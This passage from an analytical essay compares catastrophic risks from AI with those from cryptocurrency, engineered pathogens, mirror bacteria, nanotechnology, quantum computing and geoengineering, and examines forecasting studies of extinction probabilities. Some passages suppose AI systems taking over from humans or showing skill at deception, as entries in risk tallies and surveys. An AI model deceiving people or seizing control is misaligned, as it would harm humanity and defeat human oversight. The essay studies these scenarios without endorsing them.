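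The cut would delay developers but not stop them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, researchers would need a little over two years to make up for a 90% cut and about four and a half to make up for a 99% cut. Buterin accepts that the pause is a stopgap, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what a supercomputer does today.

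Each of the three bodies would have a veto, so a dispute or a hacking attack at any one of them could shut down much of the world's AI. Hardware sold before the scheme began would lack the chip, and a country could make its own hardware without it. Coinlive quotes a critic who called the proposal naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is hard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is central to the treaty because the parties do not trust one another. Buterin's chip could help with verification, but governments would still need something like this treaty to get the chip into hardware.

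In December 2025 Vitalik Buterin opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a halt to new data centres and said that people should build the pause button first, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025). But by November 2026 he thought slower growth in data centres was probably good. Frances (2026) reports his reasons in *Crypto Bubble Check*: better algorithms will soon make up for the missing computers, the world needs time to prepare for cyber attacks and biological dangers, and a slowdown would delay science far less than AI, because science depends on much besides AI.

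### Whether any of it has worked

Crypto has helped most clearly by making some people rich enough to give money away. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, sent Buterin a huge number of its coins, and part of the proceeds paid for Balvi, a fund for work on Covid and other airborne diseases. Crypto donors also gave about two thirds of the $2.5 million that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised at the end of 2017. But any source of wealth could have paid for this work, and crypto has been an unreliable one. FTX's charitable fund promised large sums for research on AI and pandemics in 2022, then collapsed with the exchange and left some researchers without the money they were counting on.

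In his 2025 essay, Buterin listed the programme's first successes, including progress on open-source vaccines, wider use of zero-knowledge proofs and a breakthrough year for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These are his own claims, and several of the successes depended little on blockchains. Community Notes, which he also praises, adds corrections to misleading posts on a social network and does not use a blockchain. The largest prediction markets use blockchains, but nobody has shown that their forecasts have prevented a disaster.

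The best test of blockchain as a tool for cooperation may be quadratic funding, a way to share out money for projects that benefit everyone. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, as far as the budget allows. If a hundred people give $1 each, their project receives (100 × √1)² = $10,000, while a project with a single $100 donation receives (√100)² = $100. The formula favours projects with many supporters over those with one rich supporter. Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, has used it to distribute real money.

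After some popular social-media personalities received large grants through it, Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many users hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups find it very hard to deal with harmful activities, as opposed to rewarding good ones. This is a serious weakness in his programme, because the worst risks from AI and engineered pathogens come from projects that somebody needs to stop.

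Crypto's record on computer security is mixed. Buterin pointed out in 2023 that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars in crypto had stayed safe for more than a decade, even though any successful hacker could have stolen it, which is a demanding test of the underlying cryptography. But Bybit lost more to one theft than most banks have ever lost to robbers. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports Buterin's concern that AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and encrypted messages. The proofs and signatures in his defensive programme also rely on cryptography, so if AI broke a method they use, he would have to replace it before they could protect anyone.

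## The case for ranking engineered biology or another technology as high as AI

The case for ranking engineered biology as high as AI for catastrophic risk is much stronger than the case for cryptocurrency. Writers have at various times also argued for ranking nanotechnology, quantum computing and solar geoengineering that high.

### Engineered pathogens

The argument for biology starts with the familiar way a virus spreads. It uses the cells it infects to make more viruses, and each patient passes them on. If every patient infects two others and nothing slows the spread, the 33rd round of infections alone would exceed the world's population (2^33 is about 8.6 billion). The virus needs no electricity, repairs or plan. Vermeer thought AI could cause extinction only if it could keep running without human maintenance, and a pathogen can spread without any from the first day.

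Biological catastrophes also have natural precedents. Influenza killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, when the world's population was under 2 billion, and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population. A fungus that people carried around the world in the twentieth century has probably wiped out about 90 species of frogs and other amphibians. Laboratories have had accidents too. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, worked above a laboratory in Birmingham that studied the virus. The following year, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant and killed more than 60 people. Beyond this record, the case for biology requires only that people could make a pathogen worse than those that have evolved and that it might get out. The case for AI depends on more unobserved steps, including a system taking power from people and then surviving without them.

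Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is among the strongest advocates for taking biology this seriously. In 2022 he warned of a future in which thousands of people could start a pandemic. If 10,000 people had the ability, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe, the risk would be about 1% a year and 63% over a century. These figures are invented, but they show how much the risk depends on the number of people with access. Nuclear weapons have not posed this problem because only a few governments can build them. However, Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons suggests that money and bad intentions do not easily make up for a lack of skill.

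The best objection to ranking engineered biology as high as AI is that a pathogen would probably leave survivors. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, and at first the virus killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had taken over, because rabbits that lived longer could infect more rabbits. The survivors also passed on their resistance, and Australia still has many rabbits. A pathogen cannot search for isolated communities, and people, unlike rabbits, can quarantine themselves and develop vaccines.

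This objection is about extinction and is much weaker for smaller catastrophes. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median participant thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as superintelligent AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably rank engineered biology as high as AI, or higher, without disputing anything Buterin says about superintelligence.

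### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) against creating mirror bacteria, which would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules. The objection about survivors might not apply to such bacteria, because they could attack crops and wild species as well as people.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some molecules of the opposite kind, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A laboratory might eventually make a mirror organism, in which all these molecules are reversed. Evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules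 at once.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Adamala and colleagues think the defences of people, animals and plants might respond so weakly to mirror bacteria that an infection could grow unchecked. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread like an invasive species. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat every ecosystem. The scientists "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They recommend that nobody create a mirror organism, even with built-in safeguards, because the safeguards could fail or someone could remove them.

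The warning is hard to dismiss as salesmanship. Some of the scientists behind it had hoped to create mirror bacteria, but they asked funders not to pay for such work. Most were sceptical at first. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the biologist George Church said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, but he later signed the warning.

Nobody has studied a mirror bacterium, however, because none exists. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist being cut up, a process that helps the immune system recognise an invader, and that they do not reliably trigger antibodies. The claim that a mirror bacterium could cause a lethal infection is an inference from those results. The British government's chief scientific adviser discussed the danger with a group of experts in January 2025. According to the Government Office for Science's notes, *Mirror life*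 (2025), the experts said that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the body might also stop it from doing some kinds of harm, but they did not know which effect would be greater.

They also thought mirror organisms were at least decades away, whereas the original warning had said at least one decade. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quotes Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, who considers them "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu's laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, so he has an interest in avoiding broad restrictions, but he also knows the practical difficulties better than most. But Kate Adamala, who once worked towards mirror cells, says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list everything that has to happen before someone can build one, and that none of it depends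 on breakthroughs that might never come.

Research since the warning has given both of them some support. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living parts. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and the article does not class it as alive. But the work shows that scientists are learning to combine the parts of a cell.

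Official bodies have mostly supported the warning about mirror bacteria. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, published in February 2026, describes catastrophic harm as plausible and finds few benefits that researchers could not get in other ways. A United Nations scientific board called for international safeguards in March, and a UNESCO committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. The people who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

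The U.S. government took the firmest action so far on 20 July 2026, when its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for a category of dangerous experiments. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and the policy says that Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such work by American organisations. The policy also leaves purely computational research largely unrestricted, though a group of officials will monitor advances that combine biology with AI. Eleven days later, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) set out a plan for the United States to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. It advised starting on laws and treaties at once because they take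 so long.

Mirror bacteria strengthen the case for biology because they might leave far fewer survivors than ordinary pathogens, which would probably leave some. They also weaken it, because they have no precedent, whereas ordinary pathogens have many, and the argument about them is an extrapolation, like much of the argument about AI. Advocates for biology therefore cannot yet point to one organism that might kill almost everyone and whose danger depends on few unproven steps.

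### Why nanotechnology lost its place

Molecular nanotechnology ranked as high as AI in 2008 but now ranks far lower. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which imagined machines the size of large molecules that would build objects atom by atom. Anything big enough to be useful contains an enormous number of atoms, so Drexler proposed machines that would first build copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines escaped, they might turn the living world into more machines, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

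In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix explained that the plan did not need free-moving machines that copied themselves. A desktop factory could hold its tiny machines in fixed positions, like robots on a production line, and feed them materials and instructions. It could make the parts of another factory, but none of its machines could copy itself outside the factory. Nobody would have a good commercial reason to build a machine that could, so someone would have to set out to make grey goo deliberately, and it would be difficult.

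This addressed the fear of an accident but not the danger of weapons, because a small factory that could make almost anything could also make arms. The 2008 participants apparently saw the difference, since they rated nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely to cause extinction as a nanotechnology accident.

Slow progress did more to reduce the fear of weapons. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical "fingers" would be too thick to place single atoms and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his design did not use such fingers, and that living cells already build complex structures with molecular machines. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has settled the dispute by building a general-purpose machine of this kind, and Drexler has turned much of his attention to AI.

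The fall in nanotechnology's rank says little about how dangerous it would be. For a technology that does not exist yet, the risk by a given date is the chance that it arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe once it has arrived:

**risk by 2100 = chance of arrival by 2100 × chance of catastrophe after arrival**

Suppose a participant in 2008 gave nanotechnology weapons a 50% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of then causing extinction, for an overall risk of 5%. If slow progress later persuaded this person that the chance of arrival was only 5%, the risk would fall to 0.5%, although nobody had learned anything new about the weapons. Readers who see only the final number in a ranking cannot tell why it changed, and a breakthrough could restore the old figure within a year. The same distinction applies to mirror bacteria. Zhu's doubts are mainly about when someone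 could make them, while the British experts' point about reduced harm is about what the bacteria would do.

In 2008, AI was in much the same position as nanotechnology. AI has advanced enormously since then, so its place near the top now depends less on guesses about whether the technology will arrive. The second factor is still disputed, and nanotechnology's history gives some reason for caution about it, because nanotechnology's most frightening feature belonged to an early design that its inventor replaced.

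### Quantum computing

In August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and the legal scholar Mauritz Kop published *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence*. They called AI "as self-aware as a paper clip", but thought governments had let companies and armies do serious harm with it through surveillance, faked videos and autonomous weapons. They feared that the same neglect would be worse with quantum computers, which might expose bank records, passwords and private messages everywhere.

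Quantum computers threaten cryptography through a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, which exploits a hidden pattern in the problems behind most digital signatures and the exchange of secret keys. The known quantum methods help much less against the ciphers that protect stored data. Searching through 2^256 keys would still take a quantum computer about 2^128 steps, which is far beyond any foreseeable machine. Wadhwa and Kop suggested that a quantum computer could try out possible keys almost instantly because its qubits can be in a combination of 0 and 1. That is misleading, because the computer cannot simply read off the result of every attempt.

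The Next Web's *Counterpoint* (2022) argued a few days later that AI was much more dangerous than quantum computing because anyone with an internet connection could build and use it, while a quantum computer costs millions or even billions of dollars. The article compared AI to a knife and quantum computing to nuclear fusion, which could do more harm but is unavailable to most people. The contrast is weaker now because few organisations can afford to train a leading AI system, though anyone can download models whose developers publish the weights.

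A better reply is that the world could recover from the harm a quantum computer might cause. A quantum computer performs the calculation its owner gives it, and it does not spread or choose its own targets. Stolen secrets and forged payments could cause a financial crisis, but engineers can replace vulnerable encryption methods before quantum computers are able to break them. The United States published its first standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024. An earlier presidential memorandum had set 2035 as the target for moving government systems to quantum-resistant methods, according to Tech Policy Press.

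Bitcoin and Ethereum use digital signatures that a quantum computer could break with Shor's algorithm. In March 2026 researchers at Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could do this in minutes. The largest quantum processors of 2025 had only about a thousand qubits and made errors too often for such a long calculation. But processors have been growing, and estimates of the number of qubits needed have been falling. In 2019 a Google researcher and a colleague estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method, would take 20 million qubits. By 2025 the same researcher's estimate was fewer than a million, although the calculation would take several days.

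Forecasts of when quantum computers will threaten crypto vary widely. The security expert Schneier (2022) placed a useful machine "somewhere between a few years away and impossible". In 2025 Buterin cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave quantum computers about a 20% chance of breaking modern cryptography before the end of 2030, with a median date of 2040. Those forecasts came before Google lowered its estimate for breaking crypto signatures. Crypto users can move their coins to addresses with safer signatures once their network offers them. People who have lost their keys cannot, so the other users would have to decide whether to freeze those coins or let a thief take them. This would be a serious problem for crypto, but much less serious than an engineered pandemic.

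### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space. Researchers most often discuss doing this by spreading fine particles high in the atmosphere, as volcanoes do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. The particles fall out within a few years, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so people would have to keep replacing them. If the particles were offsetting 1°C of warming and people stopped replacing them, most of that warming could return within a decade or two. The climate would change several times as fast as it does now, leaving farmers and wild species little time to adapt.

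In 2013, Seth Baum and two colleagues made the best case that a sudden halt to geoengineering could be a global catastrophe. They suggested that a war or pandemic might stop the flights, so that sudden warming would strike a society already struggling to recover. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied in 2018 that a short interruption would do little harm because the particles take months to fall out of the air. Several countries could keep spare aircraft and resume the flights in that time. The danger therefore depends on a first disaster severe enough to keep every country from resuming them for years. Geoengineering could make such a disaster much worse, but this is a weak reason to rank it beside AI or engineered biology as a separate cause of catastrophe.

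### Counting AI twice

AI might speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, although comparisons between them assume that their risks are separate. The Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a more powerful AI model than any then in use could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. A ranking could count the risk from such a bacterium under biology or under AI, and a reader who combined figures from different rankings might count it twice. Ord's figure for AI covers only systems whose goals conflict with humanity's, so a virus that a terrorist designed with an obedient AI system would come under engineered pandemics. Chin, by contrast, includes help with biological weapons among the six routes from AI to catastrophe.

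The choice can change the ranking considerably. Imagine 100 possible futures, 13 of which contain a catastrophe:

| Catastrophe | Number of futures |
|---|---|
| People cause a pandemic without help from AI | 3 |
| People cause a pandemic that they could not have caused without AI | 2 |
| AI takes over and uses a pathogen | 1 |
| AI takes over by other means | 7 |

AI is the immediate cause of 7 of the catastrophes, only one more than engineered biology. AI plays a part in 10, however, because it also contributes to three of the 6 that biology causes. Someone who ranks biology as high as AI could object that part of AI's lead comes from disasters caused by pathogens. Someone who ranks AI higher could answer that removing AI would prevent 10 of the disasters, whereas removing engineered biology would prevent at most 6. Both would be right about these invented figures, so a ranking needs to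 specify whether it counts immediate causes or involvement.

AI might also reduce the other risks, for example by helping researchers detect outbreaks and design vaccines. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) takes this argument furthest, claiming that a superintelligent system that reliably pursued human goals could protect people from every later danger. The order in which technologies arrive would then matter a great deal. McAleese distinguishes state risks, such as nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come all at once when people first build something dangerous.

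McAleese puts the step risks other than AI at about 8%, using Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other risks from human activity, and assuming that they are independent. If humanity has to pass through all of these and then face Ord's 10% risk from AI, the total is about 17.6%. If a safe superintelligence arrived first and removed the other risks, the total would be only 10%. But hurrying would leave less time to make AI safe, and if that raised the risk from AI above 17.6%, it would be better to let the other technologies come first.

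McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. The one-time risks of developing other technologies would add about 0.08 points a year if spread evenly over a century, so on these figures it is better to delay AI. Delay would be worse if a year of research achieved less than about a tenth of what McAleese guesses, or if other technologies became dangerous much sooner. McAleese prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which would change the order in which they arrive without rushing AI.

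AI would need to be more than obedient to remove the other risks. An obedient system might help an owner who wants a pathogen, and even a benevolent one would need the means to protect everybody. McAleese assumes that a superintelligence would have those means. But less powerful systems may help people create new organisms before any system can contain them. For mirror bacteria, containment might then come too late, because Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure could reach the whole natural world.

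## How far the probabilities can be trusted

Claims that AI is the most dangerous technology usually rest on someone's estimate of a probability. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these estimates against, but researchers can test whether well-informed people agree, whether the wording of a question changes their answers, and whether the same people predict near-term events well. The largest attempt to do this was in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

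### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

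Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then debated in teams, and each team wrote up the best arguments for higher and lower figures. The institute offered prizes for reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates it rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' forecasts.

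The table gives the median estimates for 2100. Rose Hadshar summarised the AI forecasts for the institute, and Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarised those for pathogens.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
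| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

Both groups rated AI as riskier than engineered pathogens on both measures, but their estimates differed widely. The AI experts thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. For extinction by an engineered pathogen, the gap was a hundredfold.

The figures for pathogens deserve less weight than those for AI. The institute's funders feared that a debate about deadly pathogens would produce dangerous ideas, so participants answered those questions in a separate survey, without discussion or written reasons. Only seven experts on biological risk completed the final round. The right-hand column also compares AI specialists' view of AI with biology specialists' view of pathogens, and either group might exaggerate the danger it studies. But Williams reports that every group in the tournament ranked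 biological risk below AI, including experts judging dangers outside their field.

Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. The median biological expert gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Yet the group's median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050. Accidents, or attacks after 2050, could explain some of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected their overall estimate to the particular ways a pandemic could start.

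### Why four months of argument changed so little

The institute had hoped that people with opposing views would persuade one another, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind. They suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when the forecast date is too distant for a wrong answer to embarrass anyone. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

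Slow discussion and dropouts may also help explain why the tournament didn't change more minds. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

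The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Because the institute selected for disagreement, these figures are little guide to how common either view is, but they show that knowledgeable people can study the same arguments and still give very different probabilities.

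### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the AI experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6%.

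The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. More importantly, the institute found no significant link between how well people had predicted the near future and how much danger they saw in the distant one. So neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters can yet cite their record as evidence that they are right about extinction.

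Faster progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could do all human work, or had changed the world as much. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of their disagreement is therefore about what powerful AI would do after it arrived, which can't be settled by results in mathematics contests.

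The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of forecaster. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") rather than as a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and for experts, who had mostly formed a view beforehand. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand. People rarely need to distinguish 1% from 0.001%, and someone who means "possible but very unlikely" might give either.

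### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about the same kind of catastrophe as in 2022, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Slow progress means that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

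The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow case and 67% in the rapid one. Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. The shares they attributed to AI probably include some pandemics and wars that other forecasters would count separately. The panel also differs from the 2022 panel, so the new figures are not evidence that experts have become less worried.

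The probabilities were far higher when the institute set a much lower threshold, asking whether an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters are therefore not unusually complacent about AI in general, though in 2022 they differed from the experts over whether it would kill a large part of humanity.

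### Eighteen risks above 10%

The most alarming recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds. Each expert scored the severity of only those of the 24 AI risks that were in their own area. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before.

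Experts gave "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, the highest chance, at 21.5%, and gave false information 12.8%. Even when they assumed affordable precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

In this study, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy and privacy. The table lists the highest Delphi figure alongside estimates that used the institute's threshold of 10% of humanity killed, or about 800 million deaths.

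| Who gave the estimate | What AI would have to do | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Kill more than 10% of humanity | 0.01% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Kill more than 10% of humanity | 0.35% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Kill more than 10% of humanity | 1% |
| Delphi panel, 2025, dangerous capabilities | Cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 21.5% |

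The financial test, $100 billion in losses, is the easiest to meet. If that loss is as bad as a million deaths, each life counts for $100,000, about a hundredth of the $10 million that US agencies use. At the agencies' figure, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a trial showed that some existing harms already exceeded that amount. Americans reported almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, they would lose more than $100 billion in five years, though AI is responsible for only part of this.

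The method also pushed the figures up. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the institute reports medians, and a few high answers can raise a mean considerably. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 60%, the median is 1% but the mean is 6.9%. Dividing 100 points among five boxes also makes it awkward to express a chance of one in 10,000. This may partly explain the 5% minimum, since even harm to AI systems themselves scored at least that high, though the severity scale did not directly cover it and experts found it confusing to score. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks are probably more worried than their peers.

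Readers also can't combine the 18 risks into one overall probability. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories overlap too. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could come under two of them.

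Saeri and colleagues asked only about AI, so their study cannot rank AI above crypto or above engineered biology without AI. If paper losses counted, the fall in crypto prices since October 2025 would be a catastrophe on the study's scale, because the losses were at least 24 times its financial threshold.

### Who chose the definitions

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that a small and unrepresentative group built its own values into the study of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp wrote the paper while working at institutes in the field at Oxford and Cambridge. They call the field's dominant school "techno-utopian" and trace it to three beliefs: transhumanism, which sees value in people becoming something beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it; and strong longtermism, which holds that the best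 choice is often the one with the best effects on the distant future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition would class a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that most people would agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Funding may also influence judgments about risk. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on possible risks from AI, about twice what it had given to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

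The tournament supports part of this complaint. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The funders' worries may have been sensible, but because of them participants debated extinction by AI for months and never discussed extinction by pathogens.

The best reply to Cremer and Kemp also comes from the superforecasters, who ranked AI first for extinction even though few of them had ties to the movement. The tournament defined extinction by the number of survivors, so forecasters didn't need to believe in transhumanism or in the value of future generations to judge its likelihood. Cremer and Kemp's argument therefore explains why the field concentrates on extinction, and so leaves out crypto, better than it explains why AI ranks first among the dangers the field studies.

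Cremer and Kemp want a more diverse field and more democratic decisions about what to do. Citizens have as good a claim as any philosopher to decide which losses matter most, but they are less likely to improve the probability estimates. On the tournament's short-term questions, educated members of the public did far worse than either group of participants.

### Thorstad's doubts about the evidence

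The philosopher David Thorstad doubts these probabilities in an interview on the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*. He thinks a high chance that humanity will end within a century is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. He also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which the highest estimates are for the dangers that are hardest to study. Ord's table fits this pattern, with one in a million for asteroids, which astronomers can count, and one in ten for AI of a kind that nobody can yet observe.

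However, the same pattern would appear if Ord's estimates were correct. Humanity has survived asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years, so scientists know a lot about the risk and can be confident that it is low. A new technology has no such record, so its risk is harder to estimate and could be higher. The superforecasters also broke the pattern in one case, since they thought nuclear war more likely to cause extinction than an engineered pathogen, although nuclear weapons are much easier to study. These points remove the suspicion of bias but don't supply the missing evidence, so Thorstad can still argue that ignorance is a reason to give no firm number rather than to settle on 10%.

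Thorstad has a separate argument about what follows if the high estimates are right. In Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and finds that pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing existential risk. In a simple version, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, and every century carries the same risk, r. The expected number of centuries ahead is:

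**(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r**

If humanity faces a 20% risk every century, it can expect to last 4 more centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise that to 5. If the risk is 1% every century, removing this century's risk would raise the expected number from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because people saved from this century's danger still face the risk in every later century. A higher estimate therefore doesn't make it more valuable to remove this century's risk completely, and it makes a reduction of one percentage point less valuable.

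*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that superintelligent AI is what McAleese calls a step risk, which humanity would face once rather than repeatedly. If a benign AI then removed the other risks, as McAleese also thinks it could, surviving this century would be worth far more than a single century. This is a good answer to the simple model, but it relies on a forecast of what a benign superintelligence could do, and that forecast is no easier to check than the original probability.

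### The order and the size of the numbers

Four sets of estimates cover the same three causes, so they can be compared. Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe by about 2120, and the others are for extinction by 2100.

| Source | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | AI compared with pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 2.5 times |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3 times |
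| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 3 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 38 times |

AI comes first in every row, but the estimates for AI range from 0.38% to 10%. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post complaining that combined forecasts differ more than tenfold, extends that range to 50% with its writer's own estimate.

In the tournament, those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biology and nuclear weapons. Some people apparently see the world as more dangerous than others do, or use small percentages more freely. Such an error moves all of a person's estimates in the same direction and largely cancels out when we compare them, so people might agree on the order of the risks while disagreeing about the numbers. If one forecaster gives AI 6% and pathogens 2%, and another gives 0.06%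 and 0.02%, they disagree a hundredfold about each danger but agree that AI is three times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction.

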